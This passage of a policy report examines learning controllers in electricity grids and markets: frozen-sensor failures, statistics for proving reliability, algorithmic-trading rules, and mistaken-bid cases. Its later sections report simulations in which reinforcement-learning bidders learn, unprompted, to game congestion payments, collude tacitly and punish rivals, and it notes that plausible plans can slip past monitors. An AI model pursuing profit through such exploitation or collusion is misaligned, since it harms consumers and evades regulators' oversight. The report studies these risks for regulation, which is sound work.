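where K converts a frequency difference into megawatts. When the error is negative, the controller raises generation. With made-up numbers, if an area should export 1,000 MW but exports only 600, the first term is −400 MW. If the reading has frozen at 1,000, the first term is zero, and the controller leaves most of the shortfall to other areas.

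The continent's frequency then ran an average of 30 millihertz low, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). Continental Europe holds about 3,000 MW of fast reserve, which is fully in use at a deviation of 200 millihertz. A constant deviation of 30 millihertz therefore ties up

3,000 × 30 / 200 = 450 MW

of that reserve. On the evening of 10 January, the frequency dip that regularly accompanies the change of hourly schedules came on top, and the frequency fell to about 49.8 hertz.

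The industry association Eurelectric (2019) objected that ENTSO-E's main recommendation concerned the hourly dips from market schedules rather than the frozen measurement, which was the actual cause of the incident. Eurelectric had a good case, since the grid normally copes with these routine dips. But smaller dips would also leave more reserve for the next hidden error, whatever its cause. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* later set out measures to prevent, detect and resolve such errors, which are seldom dangerous on their own.

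A frozen reading is hard to notice because the value is plausible, but simple checks can find it. Real flows fluctuate constantly, so software can flag a reading that has not changed for a minute, or compare it with the reading from a meter at the other end of the line. A learned policy might cope with frozen inputs if its training data included some. If it trained only on good data, nobody can predict its response without testing it.

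### How many clean trials prove reliability

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard that Ofgem recommends, sets four levels of reliability for safety functions. For functions that equipment seldom needs, the strictest level requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

The evidence needed for such a figure follows from a short calculation. If a device fails with probability p on each demand, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

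(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below about one in 100. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, the number in the battery provider's test plan under the AI Act. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

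Real faults are far too rare for this. At four severe faults a year, the battery would need 7,500 years to encounter 30,000. A thousand identical batteries would together encounter that many in seven and a half years, but their data would not be independent, because one fault affects every battery nearby.

The bound also assumes that the tester reports every attempt. Say a company trains 20 candidate policies that each fail exactly once in 10,000 demands on average, and gives each one 30,000 fresh trials. The chance that at least one candidate passes is

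1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the company submits only the successful candidate, its test report will look like strong evidence even though the result is mostly luck. Reusing the same 30,000 trials is worse, since the company can keep retraining until the policy handles those particular faults. An assessor needs the number of failed candidates and some test cases that the developers have never seen.

Simulated trials are subject to another limit. Let m be the share of real faults that the simulator represents wrongly. In the worst case the policy fails in all of them, so the bound on its real failure rate is about

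3 / n + m.

If m is 1%, the real failure rate could be 1% even after a billion clean simulated trials. That is the worst case, since a policy can respond well to a fault that the simulator got wrong. Only comparison with real events can reduce m, so running more simulations doesn't help. The Chilean simulations show how large the error can be, since the south survived in them but not in the real event.

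Retraining weakens the earlier evidence in a similar way. If the new policy acts differently from the old one in a share d of cases, the old trials support only a bound of 3/n + d. With 30,000 clean trials and a difference in 2% of cases, the bound rises from 0.01% to 2.01%. The tester can recover most of the loss by concentrating new trials on the cases where the policies differ. This works well for single responses, such as the reaction to one voltage dip, but less well over a whole day, because one different action at noon changes how much energy the battery has left for every later decision.

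### What carries over to learning controllers

Independent backup can greatly reduce the burden of proof. If two devices each fail in fewer than one in 100 demands, and do so independently, both will fail together in fewer than one in 10,000. Showing this takes about 300 clean trials for each device instead of 30,000 for one. The saving depends on independence. If the two share the cause of just 5% of their failures, the joint rate is

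0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,700. Two policies trained in the same simulator would probably share more causes than that. A fixed formula or a separate safety layer makes a better backup for a learned policy, provided someone tests it regularly. In Chile, several plants that should have been able to restart without outside power failed to do so, and the transmission company Transelec lost remote monitoring and control of its substations for hours.

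Testers can also inject faults. For the battery, they could freeze each input, set it to zero, make it drift or delay it. With 50 inputs and four kinds of fault, there are 200 single faults and 19,600 pairs of faults on different inputs, few enough for a simulator to run before every monthly release. Each run should include a model of the surrounding grid and last long enough to reveal a repeating cycle like the one in Florida.

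Companies could review a learning controller's errors much as they review relay errors. PRC-004 is useful because it covers ordinary mistakes as well as disasters, whereas the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The PRC-004 duty to check other locations would be especially valuable if hundreds of batteries ran the same policy. After the blackout, the Coordinador reminded Chilean companies that they must ask permission before any work on connected equipment. Installing a new control policy is also work on a live grid, and a system operator that knew the installation date could watch the plant more closely or keep extra reserve.

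Protection engineers have begun to accept machine learning, but cautiously. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, an IEEE working group report by Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues (2023), lists gradual introduction, tests of the main risk scenarios and redundancy among its criteria for accepting machine learning in the field. One existing application it describes is a neural network that detects whether the arc left by a fault has gone out, so that the line can safely reconnect. The task is narrow, and each case has a right answer.

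An engineer with a recording of the currents can usually say whether a relay should have tripped, but most decisions of a learning controller cannot be judged that way. To say whether it was a mistake for the battery to supply 30 megavars when it could have supplied 46, an engineer would have to know the state of the whole grid, the contracts and the later need for stored energy. Relay trips are sometimes hard to judge too. The Chilean investigators classed one trip during the restoration as correct but undesired, and many disputed actions of a learned policy would belong in the same category. A regulator could instead define a misoperation by its results, such as a voltage outside its limits, a sustained oscillation, a failure to deliver a contracted service or an intervention by the backup. This definition would miss poor decisions that caused no such harm.

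Correcting the error is also harder, because a neural network usually has no single setting to change, and retraining may remove the observed error without revealing why it occurred. NERC gives misoperations with unknown causes a higher severity score because they are more likely to recur. An owner who corrects a policy by retraining should therefore add the failed case to the tests and rerun all of them, including those the old policy passed.

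## Erroneous bids and the controls on automated trading

A mistaken bid in a day-ahead market takes effect hours after it is submitted, so there is time for a simple check to stop it. A relay that misoperates does its damage within seconds. In the EU, trading companies run the checks on bids themselves, and no regulator approves their bidding software before they use it.

### What Article 5a requires

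The EU's regulation on energy market integrity, REMIT, has banned insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy since 2011. A revision in force since 7 May 2024 added Article 5a, under which a company that trades by algorithm must:

- run risk controls suited to its business, including trading limits that keep erroneous orders out of the market
- use resilient systems with enough capacity, and have a continuity plan in case they fail
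- test its systems fully and monitor them
- keep records for five years
- notify its national regulator and ACER that it trades this way.

The regulator may then ask for the company's strategies, limits and test details, but Article 5a doesn't provide for certification. The company only has to notify that it engages in algorithmic trading, so a battery owner who replaces the controller's policy every month apparently has nothing new to report. The article doesn't regulate market conduct either, as the Finnish system operator Fingrid points out in its *Market Surveillance Webinar* (2025). Regulators still judge bids under REMIT's older ban on manipulation.

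The definition of algorithmic trading also covers software that manages an order after submission, if human intervention is limited, and it includes balancing markets. ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) gives examples:

| Software | Algorithmic trading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own bidding software | Yes | It sets the terms of orders |
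| An exchange's tool that splits an order or redirects the unfilled part | Yes | It manages the order after submission |
| Bidding software from an outside vendor | Yes | Complexity makes no difference |
| Standard order types, such as one that reveals a fixed slice at a time | No | The slices do not react to the market |
| Software that only forwards orders | No | It leaves the order unchanged |
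| Signal generators, which suggest trades | No | A trader checks the suggestion and decides |

The battery with a single policy clearly engages in algorithmic trading. The tool that advises traders at ESB in Ireland probably doesn't, as long as the traders check its recommendations. If a trader accepted 200 recommendations a day without reading them, a regulator could argue that human intervention had become "limited".

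In *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, the lawyers Willis and Parker doubt that all vendor software belongs on the list, since the legal definition depends on what the software does. They also explain that if one company's algorithm decides when a battery charges and another company places the orders, Article 5a binds the company that places the orders. The AI Act instead puts most duties on the software provider. A trading company that knows little about a supplier's policy therefore has to obtain test results and notice of each retraining by contract.

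ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants have declared that they trade by algorithm. Yet automated systems handled 70% of the volume on the exchange EPEX SPOT in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. ACER reasonably suspects under-reporting, but these figures exaggerate it. Only 2,812 participants traded on organised marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026, so the 671 could be nearly a quarter of active participants, and a few large companies may account for most of the automated volume.

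From 29 October 2027, transaction reports to ACER will include a code identifying the algorithm that placed the order. This will help investigators trace a bad order to a program. If every version of a retrained policy has the same code, however, the code won't show which version placed the order.

### The stricter rules for financial trading

The EU modelled Article 5a on Article 17 of MiFID II, its 2014 directive on financial markets. A detailed regulation known as RTS 6 spells out what Article 17 means in practice, but as Willis and Parker note, REMIT has no equivalent. Under RTS 6, an investment firm must:

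- test an algorithm away from live markets before deploying or substantially updating it, and have a designated person authorise the release
- block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages it sends
- be able to cancel all its open orders at once
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds
- review its systems every year, including a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

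The phrase "substantially updating" in RTS 6 matters most for a battery owner who retrains a neural network monthly. Each new network can change every price the battery bids, so RTS 6 would probably require testing and authorisation twelve times a year. Article 5a requires full testing but does not specify when to repeat it. Even under RTS 6, the person who authorises the release works for the firm, and no outsider has to examine the algorithm.

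Voluntary guidance covers some of the same topics. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2020), which the Nordic power exchange wrote with trading companies, has chapters on testing, approval and monitoring. It recommends a separate test environment, a formal approval process and a switch that stops the algorithm. It also recommends testing whether another company could trick the algorithm.

### Finland, November 2023

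In a day-ahead auction, companies submit bids for each hour of the next day, and a common calculation sets the prices. On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a small Nordic energy company, meant to buy electricity in Finland for the following day but instead offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour, at −€500 per MWh. At a negative price, the seller pays the buyer to take the electricity.

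The offer was about half of Finland's expected generation and about 100 times the normal size, according to a Finnish government note in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). The price stayed at −€500 for ten hours. Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) gives the day's average as −€203.40.

Kinect had sold electricity that did not exist, and the price gave power plants a reason to shut down in freezing weather. The exchanges refused to correct the bid. Fingrid's *A peculiar situation in the electricity market on Friday* asked companies to submit new positions in the intraday market, where trading continues after the auction, so that withdrawn plants would return. Generators stayed ready, and Kinect bought back nearly everything it had sold, accepting offers of around €70 to €80.

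These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Kinect sold about 138,900 MWh (5,787 MW for 24 hours), paid an average of €203.40 per MWh to sell it, and paid perhaps €75 to buy it back:

138,900 × (€203.40 + €75) ≈ €38.7 million.

The Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset reported a loss of about €50 million. The difference may be due to higher prices for some of the purchases or charges for the part Kinect could not buy back. Other companies also lost money.

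Kinect initially blamed an "internal system error", according to Energy Connects' *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023). MTV Uutiset reports that Kinect later told the regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000, and that a stand-in trader unaware of the error submitted the bid. An energy industry official wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts, but the published explanation omits how the error arose. Neither Kinect's systems nor the exchange's stopped it. A learning controller that took the same forecast as an input could have made the same bid.

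RME, the Norwegian regulator, found in its *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) that Nord Pool had broken no obligation by accepting the bid, but asked it to keep strengthening its safeguards. In December 2025, Finland's Energy Authority found that Kinect had breached the ban on manipulation and proposed a fine to the Market Court, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2025). Aviv (2026), who writes about energy trading rules, reports a proposed Finnish fine of €9.25 million for erroneous orders, almost certainly in this case. The ban covers misleading signals about supply whatever the company intended, so an honest mistake can breach it.

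### Other mistaken and undeliverable bids

In September 2022, Lithuania's system operator, Litgrid, mistakenly offered an exceptionally large volume of electricity for one hour in the intraday market. Litgrid could not supply it, so the country ran short and balancing prices rose across the Baltic states. Three and a half years later, Lithuania's National Energy Regulatory Council, NERC (2026), unrelated to the American NERC, fined Litgrid €21,500.

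The Norwegian zinc producer Boliden Odda sold a promise to reduce its consumption if the grid needed it. In two weeks of October 2021, it could not keep the promise because maintenance had already stopped production. In the second of those weeks, it noticed the problem and raised its price so that the system operator would not call on it, but it did not tell the operator. Fingrid reports a fine of 5 million kroner (about €400,000), which is now final. The regulator thought that Boliden could have avoided the manipulation breach by giving notice when it discovered the mistake.

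Three Spanish cases centred on software that worked as its users intended. ACER describes how three companies used bots in 2022 and 2023 to send the Iberian exchange, OMIE, large numbers of orders, most of them allegedly not genuine. The orders slowed the exchange's computers so that the companies' real orders would be first in the queue when capacity to trade with France became available. OMIE had already introduced controls on bots in April 2022. In March 2023, new market rules ranked orders by price instead of arrival time, which removed the reward for flooding the exchange. The companies could still appeal the regulator's decisions.

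Willis and Parker wrote in 2024 that every case of an erroneous order so far seemed to involve human trading. None of the decisions described here found that software alone had chosen a wrong bid. This record is only weak evidence that bidding software is safe, because a company that sells too cheaply under a bad policy mostly harms itself and has no reason to publicise the mistake, and regulators don't yet receive the codes that would link orders to algorithms.

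### Failures of the exchanges' own systems

Europe's power exchanges pool their day-ahead orders in one calculation, which also decides how much electricity flows across borders. SDAC (2024), the joint project that runs the calculation, reports that on 25 June 2024 a local fault prevented EPEX SPOT from delivering its orders for much of Europe by the 13.05 deadline. EPEX SPOT had to hold separate auctions, in which buyers could not access all of Europe's offers. German prices rose by 550%, according to Bloomberg's *Epex Advised to Improve Back-Up Plan After IT Glitch* (2024).

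EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) explains that the trading system became responsive again at 13.38, and that customers then had about an hour before the separate auctions closed. A human trader could use that hour to rethink a bid, but a policy trained only on ordinary auctions would have no experience of a separate one. Suppose a battery owner had an order to buy 100 MWh at any price, expecting to pay €80 per MWh. If the price rose by 550% to €520, the owner would pay €52,000 instead of €8,000.

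The same problem occurred again on a smaller scale in an intraday auction for 1 February 2025. Altered information in OMIE's database prevented the exchange from producing its list of orders, and SIDC, the joint intraday project, reports that exchanges from Portugal to Finland were cut off from the shared auction.

### Which checks would have worked

Companies and exchanges can apply four simple controls to automated bids. A price band rejects orders outside a set range. A volume check compares an order with what the plant can physically deliver. A rate limit caps the number of orders per minute, and a stop switch cancels open orders and prevents new ones.

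| Failure | Price band | Volume check | Rate limit | Stop switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect, Finland | No, −€500 was a valid price | Yes, with independent data | No | Only before the auction closed |
| Litgrid, Lithuania | Probably not | Yes | No | Only before the order found a buyer |
| Boliden Odda, Norway | Possibly, for the raised prices | Yes, with current maintenance data | No | Only if someone noticed in time |
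| Bots, Spain | No | No | Yes, if the exchange ran it | Yes, if the exchange controlled it |
| EPEX SPOT failure | Limits what a buyer pays | No | No | Lets a company withdraw |

The volume check would have prevented the most harm, but its effectiveness depends on the source of the limit. If Kinect had calculated its maximum order from the wind forecast, the limit would also have been 1,000 times too high. A limit based on the wind farm's connection agreement would have stopped the bid. For Boliden, even the plant's correct capacity was not enough as a limit, because the plant was not running.

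The Spanish companies wanted to flood the exchange, so they were unlikely to set themselves a strict rate limit. Exchanges therefore have good reason to run their own checks.

### Australia's rules on offers and rebids

Part of the volume check is built into Australia's National Electricity Market. Large plants make offers unit by unit, and the market operator, AEMO, checks each offer against the maximum capacity it has on file, so a 58 MW unit could not offer 5,787 MW. European day-ahead bids often cover a company's whole portfolio in an area, so the exchange has no single capacity to compare them with.

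Australian owners also choose their prices the day before, with up to ten for discharging a battery and ten for charging it. The prices must lie between a floor of −A$1,000 per MWh and a cap of more than A$20,000. During the day, owners can move volume between these prices, which is called rebidding, but can't add new ones. This limits what faulty software can do at short notice, though the permitted price range is very wide.

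The National Electricity Rules prohibit offers and rebids that are false, misleading or likely to mislead. By making an offer, the owner represents that it will not change the offer unless material conditions change. The offer is misleading if the owner does not genuinely intend to honour that representation or has no reasonable basis for making it. When conditions change, the owner must rebid as soon as practicable and give a brief, verifiable and specific reason. For rebids shortly before delivery, it must also make a fuller record at the time.

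These duties apply in full to bidding software. For a neural network, a reasonable basis is easier to assess than intention, because an investigator can examine the data and tests behind an offer. The duty to give reasons is harder to meet. A policy could rebid in nearly all of the day's 288 five-minute intervals. The owner can record that the price forecast rose from A$90 to A$300 just before a rebid, but this doesn't prove that the forecast caused the rebid. To find out, the owner could run a saved copy of the policy with the old forecast and see whether it still rebids.

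Australia has no notification duty like the one in Article 5a, and a capacity check has the same limits there as in Europe. The Hornsdale battery's offers of frequency services were presumably within its registered capacity, but it couldn't deliver the services.

### Harmful bids that pass every check

Suppose the 50 MW battery with a single policy has all four checks. Its prices must be between −€100 and €1,000 per MWh, no order may exceed 50 MW, the policy may send at most 60 orders a minute, and staff have a stop switch. The policy could still do the following:

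- It sells 50 MW in each of three consecutive hours. Every order is within the limit, but a full battery holds 100 MWh, so the owner is 50 MWh short.
- It sells 50 MW in the day-ahead market and promises another 50 MW of reserve for the same hour. Each market receives a valid offer, but the battery can't deliver both.
- A frozen sensor shows 100 MWh in store when only 20 MWh is left. The policy sells 100 MWh, and at an imbalance price of €300 the missing 80 MWh costs €24,000.
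- It sells the full 50 MW when the local grid needs voltage support, which leaves too little inverter capacity for reactive power.
- It asks too much for reserve capacity that the grid needs.

Limits on total sales across hours and markets would stop the overselling. A second measurement of stored energy would expose the frozen sensor. The conflict with voltage support needs a check that links the bidding to the grid, which an exchange cannot run.

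An overpriced reserve bid is the hardest erroneous bid to catch. Fingrid gives a simplified example of a 10 MW battery whose owner expects to earn €150 per MW in each trading period from the energy markets, or €140 from reserve energy if the battery is committed to reserve. The owner should therefore bid €10 per MW for the commitment, to make up the difference. If a policy bids €60 instead, the price is still well inside any practical price band, and only someone who knows the owner's forecasts can tell that it is too high. Manipulation law determines whether such a bid is illegal. A bid that is harmless from one battery may also cause trouble when hundreds of batteries place it at once.

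### Company controls or approval before use

Trading companies have good reason to run these checks properly, because Kinect's reported loss was more than five times the proposed fine and a volume limit costs almost nothing. Approving the bidding software would not obviously have helped in Finland, where the forecast was wrong, or during the EPEX SPOT failure. According to Willis and Parker, the Dutch competition authority found that extreme market conditions may lead self-learning algorithms to make worse decisions and are difficult to test for, which would also limit approval tests.

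However, a company's mistake can also cost others money. Litgrid's mistake raised prices in three countries, and the Finnish government feared that Kinect would abandon its commitments. A small company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of losses beyond that does little to make it more careful.

It is better to approve the checks than the bidding policy. Before admitting a company's software, an exchange could require a test in which the company feeds it a forecast multiplied by 1,000, a frozen reading and a burst of orders, and shows that the checks block the resulting orders. Some trading platforms already require conformance tests of algorithms. If the checks are separate from the policy, the company can retrain the policy every month without repeating the test.

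Exchanges could also hold any order larger than, say, ten times a company's usual volume until the company confirms it. Finland asked the European Commission to require exchanges to correct obvious errors, but stopping an order before the auction is better than correcting it after other companies have acted on the price. Exchanges would need a default for orders that arrive in the last minutes, and rejection is safer because a company whose bid is rejected can still trade intraday.

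Valid but harmful bids would still get through. Regulators rely on surveillance after the event to detect them, and ACER (2026) is adapting that surveillance to algorithmic trading.

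## Market manipulation and collusion that no one intended

Surveillance after the event is useful only if the law covers what investigators find. Most manipulation cases concern traders who knowingly manipulated the market. A learning controller can learn to do the same without anyone at the company having thought of it, because it is usually rewarded for profit and some illegal bids are very profitable.

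### What investigators have to prove

Under market abuse law, the company that places an order is responsible for it, even if software chose the price. Its liability does not depend on what the software "intended", but laws differ in how much the company must have known.

The EU's REMIT defines manipulation mainly by its effects. An order breaches the ban if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also breaches the ban if it secures an artificial price, roughly one that supply and demand do not justify. Neither test refers to intent, which is why Kinect's mistaken bid could count as manipulation. State of mind does matter for two other breaches: knowledge is relevant to spreading false information, and intention is relevant to attempted manipulation.

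A company that has secured an artificial price has a defence if it shows that its reasons were legitimate and that it followed accepted market practice. Showing that it trained its policy to make a profit does little to show that its reasons were legitimate, since a deliberate manipulator wants profit too. Guidance from ACER (2024) on these definitions is not binding, so the courts would have to decide what counts as a reason when a neural network chose the bid.

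American law defines energy market manipulation in terms of fraud. The statute, *16 USC 824v*, takes the phrase "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" from securities law. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006) implemented the statute through a rule, 18 CFR 1c.2, that prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements, and conduct that operates as a fraud. FERC must also prove the accused's state of mind. The law firm Post & Schell (2015) notes that recklessness can be enough, but that American appeals courts define it in different ways. A common definition is an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading others.

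| | REMIT | FERC's rule | Cartel law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | An order, a trade or other market behaviour | A fraudulent scheme, statement or practice | An agreement or concerted practice between companies |
| Effect | Misleading signals or an artificial price | No proof of loss needed | Restricted competition, as the aim or the result |
| State of mind | Not needed for misleading signals or artificial prices | Intent or recklessness | Some common understanding between the companies |

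Great Britain kept REMIT's basic definition of market manipulation after leaving the EU, and Ofgem's AI guidance leaves it unchanged. British generation licences also forbid generators to obtain an excessive benefit when the network is congested. This test fits learned strategies well because it depends on how much the generator gained, regardless of intent. But it binds only licence holders, and the owner of a 49.9 MW battery may not have a licence.

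Competition law has the largest gap. Companies may watch their rivals' prices and adapt to them, as long as they don't coordinate through some kind of contact. If several controllers separately learn to keep prices high, there may be no such contact. The law on abuse of dominance doesn't require an agreement, but it applies only to companies with great market power, which a company with a single 50 MW battery rarely has.

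There are good reasons to require proof of intent. Electricity prices have to rise when supply is short, and a company that risked a fine whenever its bid raised the price would bid too cautiously or leave the market. Requiring intent also separates manipulation from mistakes and hard bargaining. But investigators look for intent in emails and phone calls, and a policy that learned its strategy in training leaves none. The requirement also favours companies that never examine what their policies have learned.

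### How a policy learns to exploit a market rule

Increase-decrease gaming is a good test of these laws because every step can be a valid bid. When a power line is likely to overload, the network company pays a market participant behind it to change its planned generation or consumption. A participant that expects this can submit a plan that would worsen the overload, then accept payment to abandon that plan.

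Suppose the battery with a single policy sits on a line that overloads when demand is high. The policy buys 50 MWh for an hour in which it has no need to charge, at €60 per MWh. The network company sees an overload coming and pays €90 per MWh for the battery not to charge. The owner earns

(€90 − €60) × 50 = €1,500

and the battery has done nothing. A training algorithm needs no concept of congestion to find this. It only has to try the purchase a few times and record that extra revenue followed.

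Simulated bidders have learned increase-decrease gaming. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier sets of simulations in which RL agents learned the strategy without information about other participants' costs or networks. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of it in a model of a Swiss local network, where batteries planned their charging and also sold congestion relief. With 24 learning battery operators, the network company had to buy relief in 18.7% of hours, compared with 5.0% without them. The operators kept their prices close to the minimum and made their money by increasing the need for relief.

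A monitor that left the learners' planned charging out of the calculation largely removed the effect. Van der Holst and colleagues point out that such monitors work less well when a company submits a plan that looks reasonable for its equipment. They studied connection agreements that let the network company limit a customer's capacity the day before. In simulations with a fleet of electric cars, these agreements could reduce the cost of congestion payments by 25%, although the model assumed each side knew the other's objectives and data.

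Under REMIT, an investigator could argue that the purchase gave a misleading signal about demand, since the battery had no use for the energy. The owner would reply that the bid was real and that the battery would have charged if nobody had paid it not to. FERC has treated exploitation of market rules as fraud. JP Morgan agreed in 2013 to pay $410 million over bids that triggered payments meant to cover generators' costs. But JP Morgan's traders had designed those bids. To bring a similar case against the battery's owner, FERC would need evidence that someone had seen the pattern or had ignored an obvious risk of it.

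### Simulated bidders that raise prices

The modern debate about collusion began with Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello in 2020. They let simple RL programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market unrelated to electricity. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, and if one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while and then returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Economists call such coordination without an agreement tacit collusion.

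Electricity markets look vulnerable because a few companies meet in the same auction every day. The experiments so far give a mixed answer.

| Experiment | Market and learners | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and co-authors | Two sellers, 15 possible prices | 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring | About 850,000 rounds |
| Pan and colleagues, day-ahead | 66 generators, British grid model | Bids about 50% above cost | 102,400 market days |
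| Pan and colleagues, balancing | 30 generators already scheduled to run, same grid | Bids 4% to 40% above cost | 614,400 half-hours |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) | Four generators, seven-node grid | Prices above the competitive level; signs of collusion in two of three cases tested | 100,000 auctions |

In Pan and colleagues' day-ahead market, each generator learned only from its own profit. The bids were high but don't look like collusion. Raising one generator's bid further, with the others unchanged, did not increase its profit. All 66 generators would have earned more in total if they had all bid twice their costs, but their learning never led to those bids. Cheap nuclear plants, for example, almost never set the price, so when one raises its bid alone, its profit doesn't change.

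In their market for reserves, the learners also gained less than they could have. If all the generators had asked £150 per MWh, they would have gained £9.05 million a day over bidding at cost, but the learners gained only £0.56 million to £3.69 million. In the balancing market, a generator that raised its bid lost sales to its rivals, and average bids fell during training. Market design therefore had a large effect on what the same algorithms learned. The model treats every generating unit as a separate company and gives each location its own price, whereas Britain has one national wholesale price, so the British figures are not a forecast.

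In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for collusion itself. They trained four generators in 18 versions of a small market, with and without network limits, and chose three suspicious versions for closer tests:

- They forced one generator to bid for immediate profit and watched the others. In two cases, rivals cut their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later raised them again.
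- They retrained the generators with hardly any memory and little weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared in both cases.
- They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable immediate bid. Profits rose at first and then generally fell below the level the learned policies had sustained.

Prices were also high in the third case, but it failed all three tests. Network limits gave some generators local market power that they could use without help from rivals. A high price is therefore poor evidence of collusion. In the memory test, bids stayed high without memory, so if regulators banned memory, they would remove the punishment but might not lower the price.

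### Four objections to the experiments

The objection that learning is too slow is strong against policies that would have to learn to collude from scratch in a live market, but much weaker against policies that already collude when deployed. At one auction a day, 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,300 years, and no company would accept the losses along the way. Faster markets weaken this objection. Australia's market clears every five minutes, so 100,000 auctions take 347 days. A company can also train a policy overnight in a simulator, as Pan and colleagues did, but the policy then learns to deal with simulated rivals.

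**The programs choose from too few prices.** Two programs can easily settle on the same price when they have only fifteen to choose from. Later work removed this restriction. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that neural-network agents also charged prices above the competitive level without being told to. The generators in the seven-node market chose from a continuous range, but each controlled only the slope of its bid curve. Australian battery owners can choose as many as 20 prices a day, and no experiment described here shows collusion with that much freedom.

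**The opponents are copies of each other.** Pan and colleagues partly tested whether this matters by giving each generator its own neural network instead of a shared one, though every generator still used the same training algorithm. Bids in the day-ahead market rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.56 times cost. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) discusses a different danger, in which one seller exploits regularities in its rivals' algorithms and raises every seller's profits, so variety alone may not protect customers. Identical opponents are quite realistic in battery trading, where many owners buy their software from a few suppliers.

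**Real markets keep changing.** This is the strongest of the four objections. In the seven-node market, demand, costs and the network stayed fixed throughout each run, which makes it easy to recognise when a rival deviates. During training, part of the algorithm also had access to joint data that competing companies would not share. Pan and colleagues used a year of real British demand and tested on 36 days that were not in the training data. The policies still bid high, but the experiment found no collusion. There is therefore considerably better evidence that learned bidders will use market power than that they will collude in a changing market.

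### Alberta's tagged offers

People have been accused of the kind of coordination that researchers look for in the simulations. In 2010, five companies in Alberta, Canada, controlled 75% of the generating capacity that operators could call on. Ten minutes after each hour ended, the system operator published every offer from that hour, without the companies' names, in its Historical Trading Report. The consultancy CRA (2011) warned that this report could increase the risk of coordination.

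In August 2013, Alberta's Market Surveillance Administrator alleged that companies were "tagging" their offers. A hypothetical company that always ended its prices in 37 cents would be easy to find in an anonymous list, so its rivals could see that it had raised its prices and raise theirs too. The Administrator gave examples from ten days between August 2011 and April 2013. According to PYMNTS, the system operator called the long-run effect on prices "miniscule".

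Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, checked the allegation against the companies' offers. They found that companies could often identify particular rivals with high accuracy. One company's pattern stopped abruptly when the Administrator announced its concerns, and another's coincided with higher offers. Two large companies changed their offers with the delay expected if they were reading the report, and one of them reacted differently to different rivals.

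The Alberta Utilities Commission decided in May 2017 that the report had helped companies use their market power, and ended its publication. But the commission found that the evidence did not show coordination "in any specific instance". One expert had concluded that several companies' offers were consistent with each company maximising its own profit. Brown and colleagues object that this proves little, because companies that use signals to settle on one of several stable outcomes would also each be maximising their own profit, given the others' offers.

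Alberta's market resembled the simulated ones in important ways. In *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas describe a small number of producers who met repeatedly, knew each other's costs and faced predictable demand. But the alleged method would have required people to recognise each other, whereas the simulated generators saw only market prices and their own results. Alberta's companies also had less practice, with about 22,000 hourly auctions in the two and a half years to June 2013, compared with 100,000 in the seven-node market. The case shows that coordination is plausible in a real electricity market and hard to prove, but it doesn't show that software would learn to coordinate.

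Alberta had more success when it could examine a company's reasons. In 2015, after a three-year investigation, the same commission found that TransAlta had timed power plant outages to raise prices. Energy Regulation Quarterly describes the ruling as Canada's first contested decision on energy market manipulation. TransAlta's staff had planned the outages, whereas with a learned policy, investigators would have to infer the reasons from its behaviour.

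### What orders reveal about a policy

A fair bid is harder to estimate for a battery than for a gas plant. A gas plant's costs depend largely on the price of gas, which a regulator can use to estimate a fair bid. The cost of selling stored energy now is the revenue it could have earned later, which has to be forecast. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that system operators therefore lack a clear test for whether storage is holding back energy to raise prices. If a battery doesn't sell for €200 at 5 p.m. but sells for €150 at 8 p.m., its controller may have manipulated the market or may have forecast badly.

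Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, shows how far a careful analysis can get. He studied Australian battery bids from April 2025 to February 2026 and linked 42 batteries to 11 software providers. For each bid he asked what would have happened if the battery had offered more energy at a competitive price. He estimated the future value of the stored energy and recalculated the market result. A battery's restraint makes sense if

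own gain + λ × effect on rival owners' batteries with the same software ≤ 0

where λ measures how much the bid protects those rivals. Suppose a cheaper offer would earn the owner A$80 but cost rivals on the same software A$100. An owner interested only in its own profit would make the offer. Holding back makes sense only if λ is at least 0.8.

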